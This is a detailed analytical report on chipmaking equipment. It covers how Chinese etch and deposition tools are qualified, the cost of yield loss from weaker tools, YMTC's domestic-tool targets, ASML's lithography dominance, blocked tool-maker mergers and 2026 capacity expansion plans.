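TSMC's later decisions are more informative than AMEC's announcements. In about 2024, TSMC considered removing Chinese tools from its 3 nm lines, according to Taiwan News, which cites Nikkei Asia. Replacing approved suppliers would have been slow and could have hurt yields, so TSMC decided to exclude Chinese tools from its 2 nm lines instead. AMEC is one of the Chinese toolmakers TSMC has used, so some of the 3 nm tools were probably AMEC's. If so, AMEC was by then benefiting from the same reluctance to change suppliers that keeps newcomers out. The 2 nm ban was political, because Washington was considering rules against Chinese tools in subsidised companies'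 fabs, so AMEC's absence from those lines is not evidence that its etchers are too weak for 2 nm.

### Chang and Yin's appeal

AMEC has found it easier to sell to Chinese fabs, but Yin still thinks these fabs are too cautious. On 17 May 2026 he appeared on state television with Richard Chang, the founder of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Chang argued that Chinese tools can't improve without trials on real production lines, and proposed that fabs start with lots of up to 100 wafers. Yin said Chinese customers still choose foreign tools out of habit.

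Chang's proposed trial would limit a fab's losses. Even at TSMC's 3 nm price, 100 ruined wafers would cost about $2.2 million, and most Chinese wafers are worth far less. The trial would also reveal any serious mismatch in the shape of the finished features. But 100 clean wafers would only rule out a fault rate above about 3%, and even 3% is much too high for production. The fab would still need to run thousands more wafers before it could trust the tool.

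Yin's figure of two to three years makes the problems of Chinese tools look normal, which would help him sell his machines. It is still plausible, because established companies also have to learn how a new design behaves in production. Their advantage is that fabs want their new machines early, while still developing the process that will use them.

SMIC has bought at least 800 AMEC machines, according to Chang, so it clearly trusts the company for many steps. The appeal matters more for tools that Chinese fabs haven't yet accepted.

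### Which delays could urgency shorten?

Some of the delay is the time it takes to process a wafer. A common rule of thumb is that a wafer takes 1 to 1.5 days per lithography layer, so a 3 nm wafer with Patel's 70 layers takes 70 to 105 days. If the new tool performs an early step, engineers wait most of that time to see finished chips.

The ageing test then adds about six weeks. Engineers typically run chips at 125°C for 1,000 hours, because heat speeds up many of the processes that wear chips out:

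speed-up = exp[(E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here E is the energy needed to trigger the failure, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts and a normal temperature of 55°C, the chips age about 78 times as fast in the test, so 1,000 hours of testing represent nearly nine years of normal use. At 150°C, 300 hours would in theory represent the same period. But extra heat can cause failures that would never happen in normal use, and some kinds of wear barely depend on temperature.

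Wafers spend much of the 105 days waiting for machines. The table is based on the assumptions that queues take up half of that period, that a fab can avoid them by giving the test wafers priority, and that the tool needs three rounds of testing, with changes after each one.

| | Normal queues | Priority wafers | Priority wafers, next round starts before ageing ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer route | 105 days | 53 days | 53 days |
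| Ageing test | 42 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Three rounds | 14½ months | 9 months | 6½ months |

On these assumptions, a fab in a hurry could save about eight months without skipping a test. It could save more by starting to sell chips before the last ageing test ends, but its customers would then share the risk. More engineers and evaluation tools would also help with matching and reliability runs. None of this would help much if the tool kept failing and needed many more rounds.

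High demand for chips doesn't necessarily make fabs more willing to try new tools. Digital Today reports that chipmakers have become more reluctant to run tests on their own lines as time on them has become more valuable. Demand helps a newcomer more when established toolmakers can't deliver. The Korean news article *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) finds that more Chinese companies are seeking domestic machines because of a worldwide equipment shortage as well as American export controls.

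AMEC's experience with Korean chipmakers suggests how much time a customer's caution can add. According to Reuters' sources, Samsung and SK Hynix began testing AMEC etchers for their Chinese factories in about 2024, and two years later neither had decided whether to use them more widely. Samsung denies testing them, and SK Hynix declined to comment. Both companies are licensed to bring in American equipment in 2026, and the sources describe AMEC's tools as a backup in case Washington restricts new tools or repairs. AMEC's earlier Korean customer took less than a year to qualify an etcher, although for a different product.

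But urgency can't remove every delay. SMIC has had a strong reason to hurry since American controls cut it off from some foreign suppliers, and some of its imported tools are reportedly idle for lack of parts and service. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC still lost yield in 2025 because of problems maintaining equipment and delays in validating it.

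## What does a fab lose by using an adequate tool instead of the best one?

A fab that uses adequate tools instead of the best ones gets fewer working chips from each wafer and needs more machines to process the same number of wafers. If it badly needs the chips, it can usually accept this loss. But if a tool can't do its step at all, processing more wafers won't help.

A tool has a performance gap if it does a step with more defects, drift or downtime than the best tool, and a capability gap if it can't do the step well enough to produce working chips.

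### Which steps have which gap?

Some performance gaps are small. Lam Research's Coronus tool removes unwanted film from the edge of the wafer, where it can cause defects. In a press release carried by TechPowerUp, Lam says this may give a fab running more than 100,000 wafers a month millions of extra chips a year. But two million a year would be fewer than two per wafer, and a fab without Coronus can still make the rest.

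Resist stripping and etching for older processes also belong in this group, because many Chinese machines already do these jobs in production. *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* (Tom's Hardware) cites estimates that China is about 50% self-sufficient in cleaning and resist-removal tools.

Market shares alone can't show which kind of gap a tool has. 虎嗅网's *2026年6月三家国产半导体设备公司接连扩张 存储扩产与AI投资驱动景气周期* (2026), a Chinese business article, reports the broker Bernstein's estimates of how much of China's demand local toolmakers meet. They range from 39% in polishing and 31% in etch to 10% in process control, 6% in resist coating and developing, and almost nothing in lithography. The etch figure combines easy steps with very hard ones. The resist coating figure may be low partly because Chinese fabs could still buy Tokyo Electron's machines.

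For the hardest steps, much of the evidence comes from AMEC itself. Its quarterly filing, 中微公司's *2025 年第一季度报告* (2025), says its deep etch for advanced memory had reached volume production. A promotional article, 中华网's *全球出货突破500个反应台，中微公司先进薄膜设备成为新增长点* (2026), says several leading logic chipmakers have validated its ALD tools for metal gates. TrendForce's *China’s Chip Tool Push* (2026) reports that in September AMEC launched an etcher for memory holes with aspect ratios of 70:1 to 90:1. It also launched an ALD tool that deposits molybdenum for word lines, the wiring that connects the cells in each layer of 3D NAND.

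The table gives the most likely position in late 2026.

| Step | Progress of Chinese tools | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Resist stripping and cleaning | Widely used in production | Performance |
| Etch for older processes | Widely used in production | Performance |
| Deep memory etch | In production, according to AMEC; its 90:1 machine is new | Performance for shallower holes, perhaps capability for the deepest |
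| Advanced ALD | Some metal-gate tools validated, according to AMEC; molybdenum tool is new | Capability for some films, performance for others |
| Gate-all-around selective etch | First AMEC machine shipped in October 2026 | Capability |
| Immersion lithography | First machines in fab tests | Capability, for volume production |

### What a performance gap costs

Suppose a chip goes through 1,000 steps and has a 99.99% chance of surviving each one. If failures are independent, 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, of the chips survive. The fab then switches to weaker tools for 300 of the steps, and the chance of surviving each of those falls to 99.95%:

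0.9999⁷⁰⁰ × 0.9995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

The weaker tools ruin five times as many chips per step, yet about 80% of the chips still survive. The fab can make up the difference by processing about 13% more wafers. The cost rises quickly if the tools are worse than this:

| Survival rate at each of the 300 steps | Chips that survive all 1,000 steps | Extra wafers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 90% | None |
| 99.95% | 80% | 13% |
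| 99.9% | 69% | 31% |
| 99.5% | 21% | 337% |

Weaker tools may also be slower and break down more often. If the best tool processes 60 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, it averages 54 an hour. A weaker tool that processes 48 an hour and runs 80% of the time averages about 38. The fab would then need 1.41 times as many of the weaker tools for the 300 steps, or 1.59 times as many once it processes 13% more wafers.

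If the weaker tools are 25% cheaper, the fab spends about 19% more on equipment for the 300 steps that use them. It also spends 13% more on equipment for the other 700 steps, because the extra wafers needed to replace ruined chips go through every step. If the 300 steps normally take 30% of the equipment budget, the total rises by about 15%, before counting extra floor space, staff and materials. Almost all of this increase comes from the lost yield. If the tools were slower and less reliable but ruined no more chips, the total would rise by less than 2%.

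These numbers are only illustrative, but Chinese tools are known for lower yields than American, Japanese and European ones, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by 3DTested. The article gives no figures.

A fab that can't get more scanners can't process 13% more wafers, so it makes 11% fewer chips instead. Even then, it would probably do better to start production than to wait. A fab that waited a year for the best tools would make more chips each month once it opened, but eight years after a fab with the weaker tools had opened, it would still have made fewer chips in total.

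This supports the view that a country cut off from the best etchers and deposition tools can still make a lot of chips. Its chips will cost more, but that matters much less when customers will buy everything the fab can make. The fab may also get better at using the tools, so the loss could shrink over time.

### When more wafers don't help

The argument fails if there is even one essential step that the fab's tools can't perform. If no chips survive that step, processing more wafers doesn't help. This happens when a selective etch destroys the thin silicon sheets of a gate-all-around transistor, because the fault affects every transistor on the wafer.

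In deep memory etch, a fairly small change in reliability can turn an adequate tool into a useless one. Suppose a memory chip has a billion holes and fails if any one of them is bad. If the etcher spoils one hole in 10 billion, about 90% of chips survive. At one in a billion, about 37% survive, and at one in 100 million, only about one chip in 22,000 does. Real memory chips can tolerate some bad holes because they have spare cells and error correction, but yield still collapses when there are more bad holes than these can handle.

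A fab can sometimes work around a tool's limits by making the chip differently. For example, building a memory chip as two shorter stacks replaces each 100:1 hole with two of about 50:1, which is within the range AMEC advertises. The extra etching and alignment lower yield and add work. Chinese chipmakers did something similar in lithography when they made 7 nm chips on DUV scanners by printing the finest layers in several passes.

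A chipmaker can't always work around a weaker tool. Without a good enough selective etch, it can keep using the previous transistor design, but its chips will be different and generally less efficient.

### YMTC's 70% target

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of NAND flash, is testing how much a fab can do with Chinese tools. Its share of the world NAND market reached 13% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) article *中国存储穿越被围堵的10年*.

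YMTC's first two fabs can process about 200,000 wafers a month. Evertiq (2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied more than half the tools for YMTC's third fab, in Wuhan, which was due to open late in 2026. That share is well above the 15–30% that TrendForce's *China Memory Expansion Lifts Domestic Equipment Suppliers* (2026) gives as typical of Chinese fabs. YMTC is aiming for as much as 70% in its fourth fab, according to Wang's *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (2026).

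NAND suits this attempt. Memory makers improve it mainly by adding layers, which depends more on etch, deposition and wafer bonding than on lithography, according to Tom's Hardware. YMTC makes the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers, then bonds the wafers together.

The 70% target is ambitious if it is a share of spending, but easier to reach if it is a share of machines. Suppose lithography takes 15% of the fab's equipment budget and YMTC imports all its lithography tools. To reach 70% of spending, Chinese companies would have to supply 82% of the remaining equipment by value, including some of the inspection and deep-etch tools they find hardest to make.

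Advanced NAND still depends on foreign equipment (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*). The clearest case is lithography, for which YMTC uses imported DUV scanners. China's first domestically made immersion scanners are due to go to three other chipmakers, SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026).

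YMTC's dependence on foreign tools for deep etch is harder to judge. TechNode (2024) reported that YMTC had moved major production steps to AMEC, Naura and Piotech but still relied on key tools from Lam Research and ASML. Tom's Hardware has since reported that Naura has begun supplying etchers for chips with more than 300 layers, and TrendForce cites a report that Chinese tools could now cover the critical steps in building the vertical stack. These reports suggest that Chinese etchers can do at least part of the deep etching, perhaps with lower yield or in shorter stacks, but they don't establish that YMTC could etch the deepest holes without Lam's tools.

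Measurement is another weak point. TrendForce describes the CD-SEM, the electron microscope that measures line widths, as China's least localised type of tool after lithography. The Chinese company Wellrun has a CD-SEM for volume production at 22 nm and research at 14 nm.

These dependencies would matter more if the United States tightened its controls. The MATCH Act, as introduced, covers both immersion DUV scanners and cryogenic etchers. Even a fab with 70% Chinese tools would stop production if it lost its scanners and could not replace them. YMTC could keep using the machines it already has, but they would be harder to maintain.

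YMTC's yields so far are weak evidence of how well Chinese tools work. 腾讯科技 reports that about 90% of YMTC's 294-layer chips work, but the company built up its production mainly with foreign equipment. Tom's Hardware has also described YMTC's second fab as relying on modified older tools and slow workarounds, which make it less efficient. The third fab will be a better test. In April, Tom's Hardware reported that YMTC's plans for further fabs depended on the third reaching acceptable yields. The third fab can't have produced much evidence by November, so the 70% target is still a plan and doesn't prove that the tools are good enough.

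The third fab will also be a harder test than a pure NAND fab, because YMTC has assigned half of the fab's capacity to DRAM, the working memory in computers. DRAM depends more on fine lithography than NAND does.

Even YMTC doesn't seem ready to do without foreign tools. In 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that the company planned a trial line made up entirely of Chinese equipment, but that analysts considered complete localisation well out of reach. A year later, YMTC was aiming for 70% Chinese equipment in its next full-scale fab.

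### AMEC's Primo Domingo

On 22 October 2026, AMEC announced that it had shipped the first Primo Domingo, a selective etcher for gate-all-around transistors and for 3D DRAM, a future DRAM with vertically stacked cells. According to IT之家's *中微公司 Primo Domingo 全球首台付运，面向 GAA 与 3D DRAM 高选择性刻蚀* (2026), AMEC launched the machine in March, and the first one went to a major Chinese chip research and manufacturing customer.

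The Primo Domingo etches with reactive gas. AMEC placed the gas supply close to the chamber so that the tool can switch the gas on and off quickly, and used corrosion-resistant coatings and pipes. The wafer platform has two heating and two cooling systems. For wafer handling, AMEC reused a system it already makes in volume, so its engineers could concentrate on the chamber.

In AMEC's laboratory tests, the Primo Domingo removed silicon-germanium more than 700 times as fast as silicon. At 700:1, a 5 nm silicon sheet would lose about 1.4% of its thickness during the etch, compared with 10% at 100:1. If the machine does as well in production, it should be selective enough for gate-all-around chips.

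The 700:1 figure is a selectivity, not an aspect ratio. AMEC also advertises aspect ratios of 60:1 and 90:1 for holes in insulating films and 140:1 for holes in silicon, but these describe its etching technology more broadly. Like selectivity, an aspect ratio measured in a laboratory shows that a tool can produce a result at least once, but not how evenly it etches the whole wafer, how many chips work afterwards, or whether the ten-thousandth wafer matches the first.

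Lam's deep-hole etchers have a much stronger record than the Primo Domingo. According to a Lam press release on TechPowerUp, the company put cryogenic etch into volume production in 2019 and had more than 7,500 chambers for deep holes by 2024. The Primo Domingo has only just begun customer testing, and IT之家 notes that its selectivity still needs to be confirmed in volume production. If approval takes the usual 18 to 24 months after installation, the machine could enter production in 2028, about three years after TSMC had planned to start making 2 nm chips.

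## Why did lithography end up with one leading supplier, and could etch and deposition follow?

Lithography ended up with one leading supplier because chipmakers all wanted finer patterns, and each improvement cost more than the last, until only one company could deliver the next machine. Etch and deposition are unlikely to end up with a single supplier because they cover many different jobs, though many of those jobs already have only one or two main suppliers.

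### Leaders that lost their lead

In the lithography industry's first two decades, almost every new kind of machine brought a new market leader. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) covers every lithography product developed between 1962 and 1986. The earliest machines pressed the mask against the wafer. Canon's later machines left a small gap between the two, and Perkin-Elmer's used mirrors to project the image. GCA's "stepper" projected it through a lens onto one small area at a time, and Nikon then built a better stepper.

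| Type of machine | Leader's share of sales to 1986 | Previous leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity (small gap) | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none recorded |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The old leaders usually invested heavily in the next type of machine and still failed. Henderson and Clark attribute this to what they call architectural innovation, in which the parts stay much the same but the links between them change. Kasper, for example, made good contact machines, in which the mechanism that separated the mask from the wafer during alignment didn't need to be very accurate. In a proximity machine, the same mechanism had to hold a precise gap during the exposure, but Kasper modified it only slightly. When customers complained,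 Kasper blamed the customers' processing, which had been the usual cause of problems with contact machines. Its engineers examined Canon's machine and dismissed it as "merely a copy" of their own.

GCA made the same mistake about Nikon's stepper. It had organised its engineers by component, so few were responsible for how the lens worked with the rest of the machine, which was what Nikon had improved.

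This account relies partly on interviews held years later, and Henderson and Clark accept that other problems contributed, such as rapid changes of management at Kasper. It also explains why earlier leaders fell but not why ASML has kept its lead. If changes in how a tool's parts fit together always favoured newcomers, one of them should have overtaken ASML by now.

### From Nikon to ASML

Nikon was the world's largest lithography company by 1990, and Nikon and Canon together held 70–75% of the market until about 1995. ASML's share was under 10% in 1990, 14% in 1995, about 30% in 2000 and over 50% in 2002, according to Chuma's *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry* (2005).

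Chuma argues that lithography machines had become too complicated for one company to manage. An ASML stepper had eight processors in 1989, and an ASML scanner had 50 in 2000. Nikon and Canon made their own lenses and stages, while ASML got its lenses from Zeiss and its stages from Philips, its former parent company. ASML's modules still needed weeks of tuning after assembly, but dividing the work this way made it easier for engineers at different companies to locate a problem. In 2000, ASML took 20 to 30 days to adapt a machine to a customer's requirements, and Nikon took 40 to 60.

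Buying lenses from outside wasn't enough. GCA had also used Zeiss lenses, and Chuma gives GCA's dependence on outside lenses as one reason it left the market. ASML had a much closer arrangement with Zeiss, including loans that Zeiss repaid in lenses.

Another explanation is that Nikon's main customers, the Japanese chipmakers, were in decline. Chuma tested this with annual market shares from 1986 to 2003 and found that it explained only part of Nikon's loss of share. After allowing for Japan's decline, Nikon's share was still lower once DUV machines became standard, by an amount comparable to a fall from 40% to 32%. But the test had only 18 years of data, and it couldn't separate the effect of DUV from anything else that changed in the late 1990s.

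Nikon's technology was still competitive in 2004. That year, ASML and Zeiss agreed to pay Nikon $147 million to settle a patent dispute. ASML and Nikon both sold scanners that could print 65 nm features, and Nikon's was rated at 140 wafers an hour, compared with 122 for ASML's.

Immersion lithography changed this. The smallest feature a scanner can print is given by:

resolution = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures the range of angles the lens can use, and k₁ depends on the process. With k₁ at 0.3, the best dry scanner of 2004 could print features of about 62 nm. Immersion raises the maximum NA from 0.93 to 1.35, which reduces the feature size to 43 nm. A standard EUV scanner, with an NA of 0.33, can print 12 nm features. ASML's two wafer tables probably helped it with immersion, because the sensors could measure each wafer while it was still dry.

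ASML's lead is largest in the most advanced machines. Lin puts Nikon's market share in about 2021 at 43% for dry 193 nm scanners but only 9% for immersion scanners.

### Who paid for EUV?

In 1997, Intel and other American chipmakers set up a consortium, EUV LLC, which paid US national laboratories to develop EUV lithography. The US government later let ASML join, but Nikon and Canon stayed outside. Both worked on EUV in Japan, but neither sold a production EUV scanner.

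In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23% of ASML between them and promised about €1.4 billion for its research. ASML bought Cymer the following year to speed up work on the light source. The three chipmakers compete, but they all needed much the same machine. Two EUV suppliers would have given them more bargaining power, but splitting the money between two projects might have left them with no working scanner.

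ASML, unlike Perkin-Elmer and GCA, kept its lead when the technology changed, partly because nobody could mistake EUV for a small modification. It needed a new light source, new optics and new masks. EUV's cost also kept out the kind of newcomer that had overtaken earlier leaders.

### Why rising research costs leave few companies

The economist John Sutton offers a more general explanation in his 1998 book *Technology and Market Structure*. According to Vahaly's review of the same name, the number of companies in a market depends on how much extra demand a company can win by outspending its rivals on research.

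A simplified version of the argument goes like this. Suppose an industry has sales of S and its biggest research spender spends R. A challenger that spent K times as much would earn a × S before paying for its research. The challenge is worthwhile if a × S is greater than K × R, so the industry is stable only when:

R / S ≥ a / K

Suppose a challenger could earn a share a of industry sales by spending K times as much as the leader on research. Sutton calls the highest value of a / K alpha. If spending twice as much would earn the challenger 20% of industry sales, alpha is at least 10%, so the leader must already be spending at least 10% of industry sales on research. If the leader can afford to spend only 15% of its own revenue on research, it needs at least two-thirds of the market. A bigger market doesn't make room for more companies, because the leader's research spending has to rise along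 with industry sales.

The result changes if the industry consists of separate submarkets. Suppose there are ten equally large types of tool, and research on one doesn't help with the others. The leader in each type still needs two-thirds of that type's sales, but this is less than 7% of the whole industry's sales, so a different company could dominate each type.

Sutton's theory is hard to test because nobody can measure alpha directly, as Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* (2000) points out. According to *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*, innovation and market structure are also determined at the same time, so cause and effect run in both directions. ASML's present research spending, for example, is partly a result of its monopoly.

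### Do the same conditions hold in etch and deposition?

Four conditions seem to have left lithography with one leading supplier. The machines did one job, customers judged them by much the same measure, research costs rose faster than the sales a runner-up could expect, and customers gained by funding a single supplier.

Etch and deposition clearly fail to meet the first condition. When South Korea's competition authority examined a merger between Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, it divided their tools into 14 separate markets, partly because one type could seldom replace another, as it explains in OECD's *Merger Control in Dynamic Markets* (2019). Even two deposition companies may barely compete. Applied later tried to buy Kokusai, a Japanese maker of deposition furnaces. CCPC's *Merger Notification No. M/19/027 Applied Materials/Kokusai* (2019), from the Irish competition authority,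 found that their wafer tools overlapped in only one category, rapid heating. (Applied dropped the deal in 2021 after failing to get China's approval.)

Etch and deposition tools also have no single measure of performance. An etcher for deep memory holes needs very high-energy ions, while a selective etcher for gate-all-around transistors has to work without them. A company can therefore improve one for years without getting closer to building the other.

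A single type of tool, however, can have one clear measure of performance, such as the depth of a memory hole relative to its width. Deep memory etch is probably the closest parallel to lithography, because it has few customers and each generation is harder than the last. Even so, both Lam Research and Tokyo Electron have put cryogenic etchers into volume production.

Benton Institute's *Department of Justice scuppers $30 billion semiconductor merger* reports that the number of toolmakers has been falling as research gets more expensive and fewer chipmakers remain at the leading edge. But any one etch or deposition product probably still costs far less to develop than an EUV scanner, so a smaller company can afford to compete in one or two types of tool.

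That also makes customers less likely to pool their money behind one supplier. If two companies can each afford to develop an etcher, a chipmaker is better off keeping both in business. The Benton Institute's summary lists Intel among those that stood to gain when Applied and Tokyo Electron failed to merge.

Etch and deposition overlap more than the ten types of tool in the example, because some knowledge carries over from one to the other. Qing Wang and Nick von Tunzelmann, who reviewed Sutton's book for Times Higher Education, argue that it can be easier for a company to use a familiar technology in a new product than to learn a new technology. A firm that makes lathes for sewing-machine factories can readily make them for bicycle factories. Similarly, AMEC used its experience with plasma etchers to move into deposition. This shared knowledge makes it easier to challenge the leader in any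 one type of tool, but it also helps a few companies with wide product ranges to lead in several types at once.

### Near-monopolies in single tools

The markets for some process tools are already at least as concentrated as lithography. According to CSET, American companies had 86% of the sputtering market in 2024. CSET doesn't give Applied Materials' own share, but Applied is the largest of these companies and probably accounts for most of that 86%.

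If Applied had the whole 86% and Naura had another 10%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for sputtering would be about 7,500. For lithography as a whole, CSET gives the Netherlands 79% and Japan 17%, so the index is at most about 6,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration (Akimitsu), which is about 1.3 for sputtering and at least 1.5 for lithography. Lithography is less concentrated by this measure because its figure includes older machines that Nikon and Canon still sell, whereas EUV scanners have only one supplier.

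Lin's older figures show a similar pattern in other types of deposition and heating tool:

| Type of tool | Main suppliers, about 2021 |
|---|---|
| Electrochemical deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research, 100% |
| High-temperature CVD | Applied Materials, 75% |
| Rapid heating | Applied Materials, Mattson and Veeco, 90% |
| Furnaces for deposition and diffusion | Kokusai and Tokyo Electron, 84% |

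A high market share doesn't prove that a tool is hard to copy because, as Akimitsu notes, an efficient company may have won its customers from less efficient ones. Naura's gains in sputtering, though helped by export controls and state support, suggest that a newcomer can break into even a very concentrated market, but no company has taken any of the EUV market from ASML.

### Two abandoned mergers

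Competition authorities opposed two mergers that would have made the industry more concentrated. One was between Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, which agreed to merge in September 2013. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Applied Materials Inc. and Tokyo Electron Ltd. Abandon Merger Plans* (2015), described them as the two largest companies able to develop and supply process tools in high volume. According to the Benton Institute's summary, they would have had about 25% of the whole equipment market but closer to 50% for some tools, including silicon etchers, where Lam would have been their only large rival.

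Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron offered to sell their overlapping products to win approval for their merger. South Korea's competition authority rejected the offer because the technologies were too closely connected to separate cleanly, and a buyer that received only one type of tool would have struggled to develop the next generation. It wanted the companies to sell whole businesses instead. The US Department of Justice also thought the offer was inadequate, especially for future tools. Applied Materials (2015) cited the department's position as the reason for ending the deal in April 2015.

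Lam Research's plan to buy KLA for about $10.6 billion raised a different problem. The two companies made different kinds of machines, but toolmakers need KLA's instruments to develop their own products. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lam Research Corp. and KLA-Tencor Corp. Abandon Merger Plans* (2016), Lam could have delayed its rivals' access to these instruments. The South Korean authority adds in the OECD's *Vertical mergers in the technology, media and telecom sector* (2019) that Lam might have learned its rivals' secrets through KLA. The authority wanted the companies to sell the assets behind five KLA products that had no substitute.

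Associated Press' *Lam Research, KLA-Tencor end merger, cite antitrust views* reports that the combined company would have "served" about 42% of the wafer fabrication equipment market. This probably means that the types of tool it sold made up 42% of the market. The two companies had about $9 billion of revenue in 2015, so if they had a 42% share, the whole market would have been about $21 billion, which is less than the combined revenue of Lam, KLA-Tencor, Applied and Tokyo Electron.

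American regulators' objections were probably decisive in stopping the first merger, but South Korea opposed both mergers and could have blocked or changed them even if the United States had approved.

### Many suppliers or many small monopolies?

Process equipment is better described as many small markets, each a monopoly or duopoly, than as one market with many suppliers. A few large companies dominate most of these small markets.

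These small monopolies are still easier to challenge than ASML's. A newcomer can take on one type of tool at a time, and an established company can use what it already knows to move into a neighbouring type. Mergers could change this fastest, but the authorities' reasoning in 2015 and 2016 suggests they would oppose similar deals again.

Etch and deposition could also consolidate without a merger if one technology became able to do many of the separate jobs, as happened with lasers. The number of American laser makers grew for over 30 years because different uses needed different kinds of laser. Then a better way of powering solid-state lasers let them replace several other kinds, and the number of companies fell from the mid-1990s. No comparable technology is in sight for process tools, and gate-all-around transistors have created a need for more specialised etchers.

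Chipmakers are more likely to start buying the tools for neighbouring steps together. If an etch works best after a particular deposition, a company that sells both machines can tune them as a pair. Research on one type of tool would then help to sell another, and Sutton's theory predicts that stronger links of this kind would leave fewer companies. Applied's work with chipmakers on new designs could encourage this change, and companies that make only one type of tool would be most at risk.

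## How fast can each kind of toolmaker raise its output?

In 2026, demand for AI chips gave every toolmaker a reason to expand as fast as it could. ASML hopes to make about 1.7 times as many scanners in 2028 as in 2026, and Applied Materials, which makes etch and deposition tools, is preparing to double its output over roughly the same period. ASML's plans are only slightly more modest, but the gap should be much larger if having several suppliers were what let etch and deposition toolmakers expand quickly.

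### ASML

In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV scanners and 130 immersion DUV scanners. It planned to raise both figures by 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% increase for 2028. According to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*, those increases would mean roughly 85 EUV and 170 immersion scanners in 2027, and 110 EUV and 220 immersion scanners in 2028. In March, Patel had forecast a little over 100 EUV scanners a year by 2030, so ASML may reach that level about two years sooner.

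ASML has raised its production plans during 2026. In April it expected to deliver at least 60 standard EUV scanners in 2026 and to have capacity for at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July, orders had nearly filled the larger 2027 capacity. In October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet warned that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). He was looking for ways to raise capacity by more than 30% in 2028, and some customers were already interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030.

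The shortage may turn out smaller than it looks. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that the shortage depends on customers' forecasts, which can change before the machines arrive. Customers who fear a shortage also have a reason to ask for more machines than they need. But according to Morningstar, some have started making down payments, so they are probably serious about at least those orders.

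ASML sold 44 standard EUV scanners in 2025, so 65 would be a rise of 48% in one year. It could grow this quickly partly because it had prepared. *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (Van Gerven, 2026) explains that ASML could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the Covid chip boom. ASML then announced a large expansion of its manufacturing capability, which it could activate when needed.

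Output of immersion scanners, by contrast, stayed at about its 2025 level. Supply was already tight in January 2026, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of ASML's earnings call. On the July call, covered in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), ASML said it had been working with suppliers to speed up production again. Immersion scanners are easier to imitate than EUV scanners, and China has got much further with them, but ASML found it easier to raise EUV output in 2026.

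ASML can carry out its plans for 2027 and 2028 without building new cleanrooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). It began work on a second large campus in Eindhoven only in September 2026, so the campus should matter mainly for later growth. Until then, ASML's output depends more on Zeiss and its other suppliers, and on how quickly its staff can assemble and test each machine, than on cleanroom space.

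### Etch, deposition and inspection companies

In August 2026, Applied Materials said it was hiring and training staff so that it could double its quarterly output of systems by 2028. It had already nearly doubled its manufacturing space over several years, most recently with a new centre in Singapore, and planned to expand further in case demand kept rising until 2030. Its largest customers now give it rolling forecasts for the next eight quarters, which helps its suppliers prepare.

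Lam Research is also growing quickly. On its July 2026 earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026), the company forecast revenue of $8.1 billion for the September quarter, up 21% from the previous quarter. Some of Lam's revenue comes from services and higher prices, so its output of machines may not have grown as fast. It had added about 1,800 employees in three months, or nearly 9%, mainly to build and install tools.

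Lam spent $189 million on buildings and equipment in the June quarter, or 3% of its revenue, so factory space seems to be a small part of the cost of expanding. Parts are a bigger problem. Chief executive Tim Archer called lead times challenging, and finance chief Doug Bettinger said Lam was expediting many things with its suppliers. Archer said it helped to have factories in the United States, Malaysia, Taiwan, South Korea and Austria, because their supply chains don't all face the same demand.

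*KLA executives outline growth strategy amid accelerating AI infrastructure demand* (Hsiao, 2026) reports from the company's July call that KLA needs 12 to 24 months to add capacity for optical parts. If it decided to expand in July 2026, the extra parts would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In this respect, KLA is more like ASML than like Lam. But a shortage of inspection tools would do less harm than a shortage of scanners, because a fab can temporarily inspect fewer wafers but can't skip an exposure.

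Tokyo Electron has to raise its output of tracks, one of its main products, as fast as ASML raises its output of scanners, because every scanner needs a track to coat and develop its wafers. ASML's plans add up to 195 standard EUV and immersion scanners in 2026 and 330 in 2028, an increase of 69%. Tokyo Electron and Screen, which made almost all tracks in about 2021, would have to raise their track output by a similar percentage, or some of the new scanners would stand idle.

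### Comparing the plans

Two increases of 30% would raise ASML's output by 69%, while Applied plans to double its output. But the two figures cover different periods. ASML is comparing all of 2028 with all of 2026. Applied is starting from the quarter that ended in July 2026, and "by 2028" could mean the beginning or the end of that year. To double its output by January 2028, Applied would have to grow by about 59% a year. If it took until December, it would have to grow by about 33% a year, slightly faster than ASML's 30%.

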